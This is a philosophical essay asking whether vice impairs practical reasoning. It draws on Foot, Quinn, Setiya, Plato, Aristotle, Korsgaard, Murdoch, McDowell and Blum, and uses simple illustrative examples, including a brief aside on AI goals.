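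An example in Foot's later lecture *Rationality and Goodness* (2004) shows why she wanted such a strong conclusion. In February 1944, a farm boy from the Sudetenland wrote to his parents that he and a friend had refused to join the SS and would die for it. He said they would rather die than have the horrors of the SS on their consciences. Joining would have saved his life and probably brought him rewards. Foot asks whether his choice was rational, and she finds that two popular theories can't explain how it was.

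On the first theory, rational choices serve a person's present desires. But the boy presumably still wanted very much to live. We could say that his choice shows what he wanted most, but then every choice would count as rational. On the second theory, rational choices serve a person's own good in the long run. A defender could point to the remorse he would have felt in the SS, but Foot thinks such replies always involve some special pleading.

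Her solution comes from her friend Warren Quinn, an American philosopher. Quinn's *Rationality and the Human Good* is about conflicts between practical rationality, in this self-serving or desire-serving sense, and the moral virtues. Quinn reverses the usual order, in which philosophers begin with a theory of rationality and then try to fit morality into it. We treat practical rationality as a kind of master virtue, he says, but it is hard to see why it would deserve that position if acting rationally could mean acting disgracefully. So if a theory implies that the farm boy should have joined the SS, we should give up the theory.

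Foot holds that once we have weighed everything and found an act truly shameful, it can't also be the rational thing to do. She warns that this doesn't mean moral considerations always win, because other reasons can outweigh a promise, for example.

The weak point in Quinn's argument is the idea of a master virtue. Vogler says she has lost faith that "rationality" names all-round human excellence. If she is right, skill in getting what one wants is useful as a sharp knife is, and a murderer can have it. Quinn gives us a reason not to admire this skill too much, but he hasn't shown that it isn't a kind of good reasoning. A sceptic could also use an objection that *The Natural*, Philosophy Experiments' interview with Foot, raises to her argument about children. Someone may know that children are born helpless and still not see why he ought to help them. We might blame him for that, but he hasn't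 made a logical error. Levy (2009) argues more broadly that even if Foot has identified a sort of goodness, it can't provide a foundation for practical rationality.

Foot has a good reply about the word "should". The farm boy was in effect telling himself that he shouldn't join, and "should" normally implies that there is a reason. If an eager recruit had no desire that morality could appeal to, and so had no reason to refuse, it is hard to know what we would mean by telling him that he shouldn't join. This is a serious problem for the view Foot held in 1972. But it concerns what we can truly say to the recruit, not how efficiently he would do his job. Foot's example works only because joining would have been to the boy's advantage. Her later work doesn't support the view that bad people fail to get what they want.

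### A man who turns on radios

Another of Quinn's arguments, in *Putting Rationality in Its Place*, starts further from morality. He imagines being in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do it to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn says the state might help explain why he turns on a particular radio, but "it does not make the act sensible".

In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss assume that the man acts intentionally and that his beliefs guide him. He will go into a room if he thinks there are radios inside, but not if he thinks they are wired to explosives. There is nothing wrong with his choice of means. Yet if he stopped to ask himself why he was doing this, he would have to conclude that there was nothing to be said for it.

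The example is a problem for anyone who thinks that simply being set on an end gives a person reason to pursue it. If an urge isn't enough, something about the end has to make it worth pursuing, or at least make it seem so. If the end has to seem worthwhile, we can ask whether it is. A cruel man might wrongly think there is something to be said for hurting people, which would be a mistake about reasons.

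Someone can agree with Quinn that the radio man has no reason to do what he does without accepting that bad ends are errors of reasoning. Vogler's vicious people, by contrast, want wealth, pleasure and honour, and can easily say what is good about them. Smithies and Weiss agree with Quinn about the radio man, but they think he lacks a reason because he doesn't *feel* attracted to turning on radios. On their view, feeling drawn to something gives a person at least some reason to pursue it. That seems to imply that a man who relishes other people's pain has some reason to cause it, even if he has much stronger reasons not to. To show that bad ends are errors of reasoning, Quinn needs to show that only what is really good can give us reasons, and the radio example doesn't show this.

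The radio man could be very good at his project even though it is pointless. He might know every make of radio, carry spare batteries and be quicker than anyone else in the country.

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argues that a kind person's reasoning already includes seeing what matters, so we can't divide it into a neutral grasp of the facts and a separate desire to be kind. If he is right, we can't describe a cruel man as someone who reasons just as a kind man does but wants something else.

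### Setiya's case against a neutral standard

Vogler measures vicious people against an ethically neutral standard of reasoning and finds that they can meet it. Kieran Setiya argues that no such standard exists. In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), he holds that we can't understand what a person should do, in the sense that concerns practical reason, apart from virtues such as justice and benevolence. He opposes "rationalists", who think that practical reasoning has standards of its own. A rationalist can ask whether those standards require people to be moral, but Setiya thinks the question rests on a mistake.

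Setiya's argument, as Silverstein (2010) presents it in *The Standards of Practical Reasoning*, begins with how we judge things as members of a kind. A bad person can be a good parent, although parents are a kind of person. When two standards differ like this, Setiya says, something distinctive about the narrower kind must explain the difference, in this case something about being a parent.

Setiya then applies this to practical thought. Suppose a man always gives the most weight to his own interests when he decides what to do. This habit of thought is also a trait of character. If it could be a good habit of thought but a bad trait of character, something special about practical thought would have to explain the difference. Setiya finds no such feature, so he concludes that a disposition of practical thought is good if, and only if, it is good as a trait of character. To find out whether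 putting oneself first is good reasoning, we have to ask whether a person of good character would do it.

The most disputed step is Setiya's claim that practical thought has no special feature of the right sort. Many philosophers believe that people who act for a reason must see some good in what they do. That would give practical thought an aim of its own, and so perhaps a standard of its own. Setiya replies that people sometimes knowingly do what they consider worthless or even bad. On his own account, acting for a reason requires only a certain belief about why one is acting, which helps to produce the action. When he goes for a walk because the weather is fine, he believes that he is walking for that reason, and the belief helps to move him. He doesn't have to think that fine weather *justifies* the walk.

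Silverstein accepts the examples but doubts the alternative account. He says it describes what happens while somebody acts, whereas rationalists are interested in the deliberation that comes first. He also thinks Setiya hasn't explained why this kind of belief moves people when most beliefs don't. The philosopher David Velleman's explanation is that people have a drive to understand their own behaviour, but that would give action an aim, and with it the sort of independent standard that Setiya wants to rule out. Majors, in a review of *Reasons without Rationalism*, objects that small children and chimpanzees seem to act intentionally without any beliefs about what they are doing.

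These objections weaken Setiya's argument, but they do little to show, on neutral grounds, that vicious people reason badly. Even if Velleman is right, a swindler who knows exactly what he is doing and why seems to satisfy the drive to understand himself.

If Setiya is right, vicious people reason badly, because the considerations that would move a good person count as reasons and vicious people ignore them. But once we have said that a man is unjust, we add nothing by saying that his practical thought is unjust too. Setiya doesn't give a detailed account of which traits are virtues, which Silverstein finds disappointing. Without one, we can't use the theory to work out who is reasoning badly.

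### A definition and a prediction

Some of this disagreement is about what "good reasoning" should cover. If it covers having good ends, as Foot and Setiya believe in their different ways, then vicious people reason badly by definition, just as a forged banknote isn't legal tender. Whether they also reason worse in other ways is an empirical question, like whether forged notes tear more easily than real ones.

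"Vicious people reason badly" can be either sort of claim, and it is easy to begin with one and end up with the other. Here is an argument that does so:

1. To reason well about what to do, a person must have good ends.
2. Vicious people have bad ends.
3. So vicious people reason badly about what to do.
4. People who reason badly about what to do tend to fail at what they attempt.
5. So vicious people tend to fail at what they attempt.

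The first three lines are fine if we accept the definition in line 1, but they show only that vicious people have bad ends. They don't show that vicious people are bad at working out how to get what they want. Line 4 sounds like common sense because it makes us think of people who are bad at this, such as those who forget deadlines and trust the wrong business partners.

The problem becomes clear if we replace "reason badly about what to do" with "have bad ends" in both places. Line 3 then repeats line 2, and line 4 becomes "People who have bad ends tend to fail at what they attempt", which is what the argument was supposed to prove. If we replace the phrase with "plan badly" instead, line 4 is plausible, but line 3 no longer follows from lines 1 and 2.

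On Foot's later view, a swindler does not act rationally, even if swindling makes him rich. His success shows that he is good at getting money, but not that he reasons well, so it doesn't refute this view. The view also doesn't depend on the claim that justice is always in a person's interest, which Foot had given up by 1972.

Line 5 could still be true, but it needs evidence from outside the definition and a measure of success that a vicious person and a decent one would both accept, such as whether a bridge stayed up or a customer signed.

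To test Hume's prediction that knaves tend to overreach, we would have to count all knaves, including those no one has suspected. These are hard to find because knaves who never overreach appear honest.

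## Whether vice divides a person and spoils planning

Hume's knaves have a workable plan, to cheat only in moderation, but they fail because they can't stick to it when tempted. If vice usually had this effect, vicious people would be bad at getting what they want, however we defined good reasoning. They might know exactly what they wanted and how to get it, yet keep abandoning one aim for another. Plato argued that injustice does something like this to people.

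### Thieves who rob one another

Near the end of Book 1 of Plato's *Republic* (351c–352d), Socrates debates Thrasymachus, who thinks that injustice on a large enough scale is stronger than justice. Socrates asks whether a city, an army or a band of thieves could do anything at all if its members injured one another, and Thrasymachus agrees that they couldn't. Injustice makes people hate and fight each other, so even a gang needs some justice among its members to rob anyone else. Socrates then moves from a gang to two people, who will quarrel if they are unjust, and finally to one person. He concludes that injustice must have the same effect inside that person, leaving him "incapable of action because he is not at unity with himself".

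Thrasymachus gives in, saying that he doesn't want to displease the company, but he could have objected that the members of a gang only have to keep faith with each other. If they share their takings fairly and beat up shopkeepers, they are well organised and still thoroughly unjust. Socrates answers that such people are only "half-villains", because complete villains would have turned on each other. This saves his claim, but any gang that succeeds now counts as partly just, so no successful gang could ever be evidence against him.

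The step from a gang to one person is also doubtful. Thieves can cheat each other, but a man who swindles a widow hasn't obviously cheated any part of himself. Plato needs the soul to have parts that can conflict, and in Book 4 he describes three: reason, spirit (the part that gets angry and cares about honour) and appetite. He describes justice as the condition in which reason rules and the other two accept it. An unjust soul is then disordered by definition, but we still need a reason to think that a man who swindles widows has a soul like that.

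### The tyrannical man

In Book 9 of *The Republic*, Plato describes what he considers the worst disorder. Nearly everyone has some lawless desires, Socrates says, but most people experience them only in dreams. The tyrannical man falls into bad company when he is young, and his companions plant a master passion in him, which Plato compares to a monstrous winged drone. He loses what is left of his shame and starts to do in waking life what others only dream about. He spends his income, goes into debt, cheats his parents and then robs them, and moves on to burgling houses and temples. Socrates concludes that a soul in this state, taken as a whole, is the least able to do what it wants.

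This man seems to be a very poor planner, and Julia Annas, a historian of ancient philosophy, objected that "Plato's tyrant would not last a week". Johnstone (2015), in *Tyrannized Souls*, replies that a single persistent desire, for as much bodily pleasure as he can get, rules the man. This desire gives his life a direction, and he becomes ruthless in pursuing the money and power he needs to satisfy it. Johnstone compares him to a drug addict, who may be in constant turmoil and yet pursue the drug single-mindedly.

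The comparison shows that a person with a chaotic soul can have a fixed aim, but it is weaker evidence that he can wait to achieve it. The tyrannical man spends money as soon as he gets it, and taking over a city presumably requires him to save some of it for a while. Socrates expects most such men to end up as thieves, cutpurses and informers, and only a few to become tyrants.

Plato's ranking of bad characters is also awkward for the argument in Book 1, because the characters don't become steadily less purposeful as they get worse. He ranks the tyrannical man just below the "democratic" man, who treats all his appetites as equals and, on Johnstone's reading, has no overall goal. The oligarchic man, who hoards money and holds down his wasteful desires by force, ranks above both. He would be the best of the three at getting a canal dug, but the democratic man has less sense of direction than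 the tyrannical man despite being morally better.

### Korsgaard on making oneself an agent

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard has revived Plato's comparison between a soul and a city and joined it to Kant's ethics. In *Self-constitution*, Korsgaard (2009) argues that people make themselves into agents through how they choose. In *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, Garnett (2011) illustrates the idea with Canada. A Canadian pundit who demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology speaks only for himself, but when the foreign minister demands it, Canada has demanded it, because its constitution gives the minister this role. Korsgaard thinks a person needs a similar constitution, so that what he does comes from him as a whole and not just from an urge inside him.

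Korsgaard starts from the fact that human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need a principle for choosing among their desires, and they must be prepared to apply it again in similar circumstances. Someone who had no such principle, and simply went along with each desire as it came, would be what she calls "a mere heap" of impulses, with nobody there to choose among them. She concludes that anyone trying to act at all is trying to follow such principles.

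This seems to make bad action impossible, since a person who broke the principles wouldn't be acting. Korsgaard replies that a bad action is still an action, but a defective one, just as a house with a leaking roof is a defective house. In her view, behaviour stops being action only when it completely fails to meet the standard the principles set.

Garnett isn't convinced that acting requires a general principle. He borrows an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a mother decides that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption but can't bring herself to sign the papers. She still thinks she has most reason to sign, and she needn't think that other mothers should keep their children in the same situation, or even that she should do so again with another child. Yet keeping the child seems to be very much her own act.

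Garnett also points out that Korsgaard's argument about the heap seems to be all or nothing, because a person either has a principle of choice or doesn't. To allow for degrees of defectiveness, Korsgaard has to add that some principles unify a person better than others, and he finds that she argues for this only implicitly.

The second difficulty matters most here, because bad people can have principles. A swindler who always takes other people's money when he can do so safely is following a rule, and he would follow it again tomorrow. Korsgaard distinguishes acting on a universal principle from acting on one that all rational beings could share in a workable system of cooperation, and counts only the second as morality. The swindler isn't a heap of impulses, so she needs a further argument to show that his principle unifies him less than an honest man's does. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective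 Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, objects that Korsgaard's theory can't adequately account for evil.

Even if the further argument works, it may not imply that the swindler fails to get the money. Korsgaard requires an action to have both efficacy, which means taking suitable means to an end, and autonomy, which means that the action is the person's own doing. An action could fall short in autonomy and still be very effective.

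### Two portraits in Aristotle

Scholars disagree about how much Aristotle keeps of Plato's view that the vicious person is internally divided. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the vicious person seems to be undivided, but in Book 9, chapter 4, bad people are in conflict with themselves. Müller (2015), in *Aristotle on Vice*, calls the first portrait "principled" and the second "conflicted".

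Much of the case for the principled reading rests on the point that the intemperate guest at the dinner party eats the third helping by decision and doesn't regret it. Terence Irwin's argument starts from Aristotle's view that a decision rests on a wish, which belongs to the rational part of the soul. If a vicious person's reason only found ways to satisfy his appetites, he would never make a decision in this sense. Since Aristotle insists that he does, Irwin concludes that both parts of the vicious person's soul accept the guidance of reason, though his reason is mistaken about what is good.

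Annas reads Book 7 in much the same way. She writes that Aristotle's bad man has "systematically perverted ends" and believes in what he is doing, whereas Plato's is "a pathetic mass of conflicts". Annas (2023) again follows Aristotle in describing the vicious person as feeling no conflict or regret about doing something cruel or mean, unlike the weak-willed person, who regrets it as a lapse.

Roochnik (2007), in *Aristotle's Account of the Vicious*, also points out that Book 7 begins by listing three bad states and pairing each with its opposite, including vice with virtue and weakness of will with self-control. If the vicious person felt torn, he would start to resemble the weak-willed person, and the scheme would no longer distinguish the two. Roochnik illustrates vice with a man who hits somebody without having lost his temper, because he feels a mild urge to and sees nothing wrong with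 assault.

The bad people of Book 9, by contrast, have an appetite for one thing and wish for another (1166b7–8), and they choose harmful pleasures over what they themselves think good. When they hold back from something, one part of them is pained and another is pleased, as if the two were pulling them apart. They look for company because they can't stand to be alone with their memories, and some of them kill themselves. Aristotle also says in Book 3 (1119b7–10) that the desire for pleasure is insatiable in someone without understanding, and that strong appetites can "knock out" a person's reasoning.

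Annas and Roochnik both conclude that Aristotle contradicts himself. Roochnik forgives him, on the grounds that people see the wicked sometimes as chillingly calm and sometimes as secretly tormented. Müller thinks there is no contradiction, because he believes Book 7 also describes a conflicted person.

Müller's case depends partly on which verb the adverb "always" modifies. At 1146b22–23, in roughly the Greek word order, Aristotle says that the intemperate person acts "thinking always one should pursue the present pleasure". If "always" goes with "pursue", the person has a policy of pursuing every pleasure at hand. If it goes with "thinking", he has no policy and merely thinks, each time a pleasure comes along, that he should pursue it. Müller prefers the second reading because of the word's position, and because he doubts that anyone who had thought about pleasure for long would adopt such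 a stupid policy.

He gives the example of a coward who throws away his shield and runs, thinking at that moment that safety matters more than anything. On another day the same man commits adultery or drinks heavily without a thought for his safety. The man has a settled character, since we can rely on him to behave like this, but he has no stable aim. Müller explains the regrets of Book 9 in a similar way. The bad person feels no conflict when he acts, and later wishes that things had turned out differently only because he suffered for what he did.

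Solis's objections about wishes and the city with bad laws still count against Müller's account of Book 7. Müller is more persuasive on Book 9, because the chapter in question makes clear that not all bad people have settled purposes.

### Decay, regret and one decent wish

Thomas Brickhouse tries to keep both portraits, the principled man of Book 7 and the conflicted man of Book 9, by treating them as the same man at different stages of life. As Roochnik reports the proposal, a vicious man might begin methodically, planning to earn a great deal of money and spend it on pleasure. But his appetites grow as he indulges them, until they drive out his reasoning and ruin his plan. He is then conflicted, and angry with himself for not having been more disciplined.

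If this happened to most vicious people, vice would damage planning in the long run even when it started out well organised. But Aristotle never describes such a decline, and Roochnik notes that the intemperate man of Book 7 often acts with little or no appetite, so it is odd to make appetite the cause of his ruin. Solis adds that a young man could just as easily change in the opposite direction, learning to plan because his violent appetites keep spoiling his fun, and ending up calmer and more calculating than he began. Neither reading of Aristotle shows which change is more common, because that depends on how people's lives go.

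Karen Nielsen gives the most general account of vice in this debate. In *Vice in the Nicomachean Ethics* (2017), she argues that every vice, whether of excess or deficiency, is what Aristotle calls "ignorance in the decision". In *Filosofisk supplement's An Interview with Karen M. Nielsen*, she explains this as a wrong conception of the good one should aim at. Her account places the fault in the starting point of practical reasoning, as Aristotle does, and by itself implies nothing about inner turmoil.

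Nielsen then has to explain why vicious people regret their lives in Book 9. According to *Vice in ancient philosophy* (2025), a review of her book on the subject in Bryn Mawr Classical Review, she thinks their lives fail to satisfy them by their own standards, because they always want more than they have and more than other people have. That is a good reason not to envy them, but it doesn't show that they plan badly, since a man can meet every target he sets himself and then want a bigger one.

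Solis himself takes the two portraits to describe two sorts of vicious people, whom he calls incurable and curable. Igor, who grew up without meeting anyone who might have changed him, is incurable. Solis contrasts him with Connor, who had the same upbringing but once spent a holiday in a place where people frowned on overindulgence. Connor learned restraint there and came to see its value. At home he soon went back to his old ways, but he never quite lost the wish to live differently. That wish is too weak to change what he does, but it makes him disgusted with himself.

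On this account, Connor is divided *because* there is still something decent in him, while Igor, who is worse, is at unity with himself. This is nearly the reverse of what Socrates told Thrasymachus.

### Twelve months and a change of aim

A small example can separate the effects of having a bad aim from the effects of changing aims. Suppose that Dev runs fundraising appeals for a hospice, and Carl runs investment frauds, each of which requires winning over a victim. Both men have twelve months and can work on only one project at a time. An appeal or a fraud brings in 10 after four unbroken months of work and nothing if abandoned sooner. If both stick to what they are doing, each finishes three projects and takes in 30.

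Now suppose each of them changes his mind every three months about what is worth doing. Dev leaves the hospice for a donkey sanctuary, then a flood appeal, then a youth choir. Carl gives up investment fraud for forged paintings, then blackmail, then stolen cars. Both work all year but abandon each of their four projects a month before finishing it, so they earn nothing.

| | Keeps the same aim | Changes aim every three months |
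|---|---|---|
| Good aim | 30 | 0 |
| Bad aim | 30 | 0 |

Changing aims is the only thing here that lowers a person's total, and it lowers Dev's as much as Carl's. A bad aim would lower the total only if it made the person change aims more often.

The damage also depends on how long the projects take. If Carl changed his aim every six months, he would finish one project in each half of the year, waste two months each time, and earn 20. If his projects took one month and paid 2.5 each, he could keep changing his aim every three months and still earn 30. An unstable criminal might therefore do well at picking pockets but badly at anything that needs a year's preparation, which fits Plato's expectation that most tyrannical men will be petty thieves.

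Suppose, for illustration, that half of all bad people and a fifth of good people changed their aims every three months. Bad people would then earn 15 on average and good people 24. Someone who knew only that Carl was bad would have reason to expect less from him. Someone who had watched him work at the same fraud for a year would not, because the lower average comes entirely from people who keep changing their aims. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI system, though whether an AI's goals are unified enough to be steady is a separate question.

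### Clever, steady and bad

Müller thinks that Aristotle's vicious people have no stable idea of the good, but he says they can still deliberate about how to reach their goals and be "as clever" as anybody. They can even have long-term goals and run a Ponzi scheme, as the swindler did. But they stay committed only as long as they find the scheme pleasant. Most frauds don't require a lifetime of commitment, which Müller thinks would take a good deal of luck.

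Müller also recognises that some bad people have firm principles, such as religious extremists and power-hungry manipulators. He thinks they are most like the self-controlled guest at the dinner, only in reverse. The guest resists his appetite, whereas the fanatic feels pity for his victims and overcomes it because he thinks he should. Müller's example is Medea, who in Greek myth has to silence her love for her children before she kills them.

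Medea's case shows that a person can have inner conflict without having unstable aims. She is in agony and carries out her plan anyway. Similarly, the self-controlled guest is conflicted at every dinner but reliably refuses the food. Conflict spoils a plan when the person gives in to opposing desires often enough, and the fanatic usually doesn't give in. The fanatic who sleeps on the floor and eats bread may have had a lot of practice at resisting such desires.

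On Müller's reading, though, the fanatic isn't vicious in Aristotle's sense, because he guides his life by a reasoned idea of the good, however terrible. So even if everyone Aristotle would call vicious lacks stable aims, fanatics may still have them and be dangerous. Socrates similarly classed successful robbers as only half-villains. If we stop calling people vicious once they show enough unity to succeed, we can't use the failures of the rest to predict how wicked people in general will do.

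Nielsen thinks that cleverness makes vicious people "so terrifying" and that a "vicious klutz" would frighten us much less. She adds that people without scruples have more options. Dev, for instance, can't blackmail people to raise money for the hospice, but Carl can use blackmail whenever it pays better than fraud. If Carl is steady, his lack of scruples might take him well above 30.

### When other people stop cooperating

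Bad people may also fail because nobody will work with them. This is the most convincing part of the argument about the thieves. If one robber keeps stealing from the others, they will throw him out or stop telling him where the money is. In Book 9, Plato says that the tyrannical man never experiences true friendship, and that if he becomes an actual tyrant he will be afraid to leave his house. He compares the tyrant to a rich man with fifty slaves. In the city the owner feels safe because the other citizens would come to his aid. If a god carried him and his household into the wilderness, he would be terrified of his slaves and have to flatter them.

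The owner reasons as well in the wilderness as he did in the city. He has lost his protection, and he is right to be afraid. A tyrant who stays at home because half the city wants to kill him may also be judging his situation well. If word gets round after Carl's first fraud and nobody will invest with him again, he will earn 10 that year instead of 30, even if he planned as carefully as before. He may have been wrong not to expect this, but an honest trader can also misjudge what his customers will put up with.

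We can tell the two kinds of loss apart by imagining the person somewhere nobody has heard of him. If Carl does well again in a new town, his trouble was other people's distrust, but if he starts three schemes there and finishes none, the trouble is in him. The perfectly unjust man imagined in Book 2 of Plato's *Republic* would escape the distrust without moving, because everyone believes he is just.

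Distrust can eventually limit what a person knows, even if it doesn't impair his reasoning. Plato says that tyrannical men spend their time with flatterers. If a ruler's advisers are all afraid of him, they will tell him that the harvest was good and the army is loyal whether or not this is true, and he may plan very competently from false information.

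## How character affects what a person notices

According to the claim about noticing, vice can keep a person from seeing morally important things that are right in front of them. This differs from the case of a tyrant whose flatterers keep the facts from him. The modern versions of the claim mostly come from the work of Iris Murdoch, an Irish-British philosopher and novelist. She thought that the moral philosophers of her day paid too much attention to choices and too little to what people see before they choose.

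### The mother-in-law

Murdoch's best-known example is in *The Idea of Perfection*, which *The Yale Review* published in 1964. A mother, M, feels that her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished and sometimes rude, and dislikes D's accent and clothes. M is a very correct person, so she behaves beautifully to D and never lets her opinion show. Murdoch suggests imagining that D has since emigrated or died, so that whatever happens next happens entirely in M's mind.

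M could go on believing for the rest of her life that her poor son married a silly, vulgar girl. But she admits to herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and she decides to look again. Gradually D comes to seem refreshingly simple instead of vulgar, and spontaneous instead of undignified, though M's outward behaviour doesn't change at all.

Murdoch thinks M has done something morally good, although nobody could have observed it. She calls what M did "attention", a word she borrowed from the French philosopher Simone Weil, and describes it as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". Attention affects conduct because, as she writes in the same essay, "I can only choose within the world I can see". A mother-in-law who sees D only as a silly girl won't ask for her advice, because the idea will never occur to her.

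In Murdoch's view, the main obstacle to attention is the self. *Iris Murdoch on God, Good, and the Limits of Science* (Gomes 2026) explains that she took from Sigmund Freud a picture of the mind as a largely mechanical system of selfish energy. This system produces flattering, consoling fantasies that hide what is really there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* distinguishes such fantasies from ordinary self-interest. A merely self-interested man may know that someone else needs the last seat and take it anyway, whereas a man who is fantasizing misperceives the other person. Sometimes a fantasy ends suddenly. In a passage that Mary Midgley quotes in an essay on Lewisiana, Murdoch describes brooding at her window over some injury to her prestige until she sees a hovering kestrel and everything changes.

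Murdoch acknowledges that M might have changed her mind only because she couldn't bear to think that her son had made a mistake, and that some people would say she was deluding herself. Murdoch stipulates that she wasn't. So the example illustrates how jealousy could distort someone's view and goodwill correct it, but it isn't evidence that goodwill usually makes people more accurate.

It is also unclear how much M got wrong at first. "Noisy" and "cheerful" can describe the same laugh, and M could probably have predicted how loud Sunday lunch would be equally well before and after her change of heart. Before it, though, she might have been worse at predicting whether D would look after her if she fell ill.

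The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Murdoch neglects the stereotypes people absorb from their society. M's snobbery, for instance, probably came from her social class. Someone can absorb a false view of a group without having a settled vice, so misreading people isn't a reliable sign of bad character.

### A sensitivity that no rule captures

McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* gives a similar account of virtue. A kind person reliably acts kindly when the situation requires it, and does so *because* the situation requires it. So she must be aware each time that it does. McDowell calls this awareness a reliable sensitivity, "a sort of perceptual capacity".

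He then argues that the virtue is the sensitivity itself. If a woman helped people only when it would improve her reputation, her help wouldn't be kind. A kind person needs no extra incentive, so what she sees in the situation is enough to explain what she does. A virtue is whatever state of a person explains her virtuous actions, and here that state is the sensitivity.

A kind person has to notice more than feelings. Suppose a teacher could cheer up a miserable pupil by giving him a prize that another pupil has won. A teacher who noticed only feelings would hand it over. To act well, she also has to see that the winner has a right to the prize, which is a matter of fairness. McDowell concludes that nobody can fully possess one virtue without possessing them all. If that is correct, a miser's greed should eventually spoil his kindness too, and people who seem brave but mean can't be fully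 brave.

McDowell thinks nobody could state what the kind person knows as a set of rules, because however subtle the rules were, applying them mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Many people would infer that she has only feelings or habits, but McDowell argues that she can still have knowledge, using an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes the correct numbers up to 1000, continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is still doing the same thing. Everything he wrote earlier was compatible with his continuing this way. McDowell thinks the rest of us agree on how to continue because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and that we can't replace this sense with some mechanism in the head that guarantees the next number. If arithmetic depends on a shared sense of similarity and is still knowledge, ethics can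 be knowledge too.

This removes one reason for denying that kind people know something, but it doesn't establish that they do. People rarely disagree about how to add 2, but they often disagree about what kindness requires. McDowell grants that mathematics has no such hard cases and calls this a significant fact.

He also describes how the sensitivity leads to action. Suppose a woman is about to leave for a party when she learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort. She knows that the party will be fun, that the host expects her, and that her friend is unhappy. Her whole idea of how to live makes her friend's unhappiness stand out from the other facts. That fact, combined with her concern for her friends, leads her to miss the party. Someone else could know the same facts, but have the party stand out instead. In terms of the practical syllogism, character helps determine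 which of the facts a person knows becomes the premise about the case at hand.

### Silenced reasons

On McDowell's account, the friend's trouble *silences* the fun of the party for the virtuous woman, so that in this situation the fun is no reason to go at all, rather than a reason that is outweighed. McDowell uses this idea to explain how Aristotle's temperate dinner guest differs from the self-controlled one. If the temperate guest judged that the pleasure of a third helping was slightly outweighed, we would expect her to feel some pull towards the food, as the self-controlled guest does. She feels none because the pleasure gives her no reason to eat on this occasion. The self-controlled and weak-willed guests see roughly what she sees, but desire clouds their view.

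Many philosophers find this picture of virtue unrealistic. Vigani (2019), in *Virtuous Construal*, reports Simon Blackburn's complaint that it describes a "god-like nature" that nobody has. She also reports Jeffrey Seidman's example of an honest shopkeeper whose struggling business can be saved only by cheating. It seems absurd to say that he loses nothing that matters if he lets the business fail. But giving up the idea also creates a problem. According to *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control*, if virtue can involve a real loss that a good person justifiably regrets, there is no principled reason why she can't also feel torn.

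Vigani defends McDowell's claim partly by limiting it to cases where virtue clearly requires something. The claim doesn't mean that good people fail to notice the risks. A courageous soldier has to know how dangerous it is to stay at his post, because the size of the risk helps determine whether courage requires him to stay. Once he sees that it does, he is still aware of the danger but no longer counts it as a reason to run.

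So a person can know a fact without treating it as a reason. Vigani also suggests that silencing may not be confined to the virtuous. If so, a greedy man might know exactly how much a stranger will lose and still see that loss as no reason at all for restraint.

### Passengers on a crowded train

In *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1991), the American philosopher Lawrence Blum describes two people, John and Joan, sitting on a crowded underground train. A woman standing near them with two full shopping bags is uncomfortable. John is aware of the woman and her bags but doesn't notice her discomfort. Joan notices it straight away, so she sees a reason to offer her seat that John doesn't see, even though he might offer his at once if somebody pointed out the woman's discomfort.

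In another of Blum's cases, a manager called Theresa has to make arrangements for Julio, an employee with a painful leg condition. She knows about the condition but doesn't take in how much it hurts him, and she thinks he should pull himself together. In a third case, Tim, a white man, is waiting for a taxi near a black woman and her daughter. When a taxi drives past them and stops for him, he feels only relief because he hasn't yet seen what happened as an injustice, though he saw all of it.

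These people go wrong at different points. Before Joan gives up her seat, she has to notice the woman's discomfort. She then has to apply a suitable concept to it, such as "struggling" rather than "making a fuss". Finally, she has to treat it as a reason to act. We can separate these steps by adding passengers to Blum's train example.

| Passenger | Notices the discomfort? | Describes it fairly? | Treats it as a reason to help? |
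|---|---|---|---|
| John, lost in his own thoughts | No | No | No |
| A snob, who thinks the woman is making a fuss | Yes | No | No |
| An idler, who sees that she is worn out and stays seated | Yes | Yes | No |
| A pickpocket, who sees that she is worn out and has both hands full | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joan | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Philosophers who say that vice distorts perception don't always specify which step they mean, and different vices probably affect different steps. Self-absorption keeps people from noticing things. Jealousy and snobbery mostly affect how people describe what they notice, as they did with M. Greed can change what a person counts as a reason without making him any worse at noticing or describing things.

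The step affects how far the damage spreads. If John is always like this, he will be a poor waiter and a worse nurse, because both jobs depend on noticing discomfort. One lapse would show very little, since he might be tired. Similarly, the snob may be surprised when her cleaner resigns. But the pickpocket's vice hasn't made him miss anything, and he may even have noticed the woman before Joan did.

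People can also make up for poor perception by inference. Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, compares seeing moral features with seeing what a picture depicts. Most people who look at a painting of a bowl of fruit see the fruit. Someone with a certain kind of brain injury might see only lines and colours, but could in principle infer that they represent fruit by looking up the shapes in a very long rule book. Similarly, John could learn that people who keep shifting their weight and changing hands are usually tired. He would be slower than Joan and would miss unusual cases, but he would often be right.

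### Cruelty and brutality

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the British philosopher Bernard Williams observed that cruelty, unlike brutality, requires the same sensitivity to others' feelings as sympathy. A brutal man may knock someone over without caring or noticing whether it hurts, but a cruel man wants it to hurt, so he needs to know which remark will humiliate his wife and when she is about to cry. Con men read people well for similar reasons. Cruel people's skill at causing suffering is evidence against the claim that vice makes people blind to it.

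Julius King, a character in Murdoch's novel *A Fairly Honourable Defeat* (1970), is quick to see other people's vanity and uses it to manipulate and harm them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that his attention may be accurate but isn't just or loving. Murdoch never thought accurate attention was enough, so Julius doesn't refute her. But if she also holds that a just and loving gaze shows people as they really are, she has to explain what Julius is missing.

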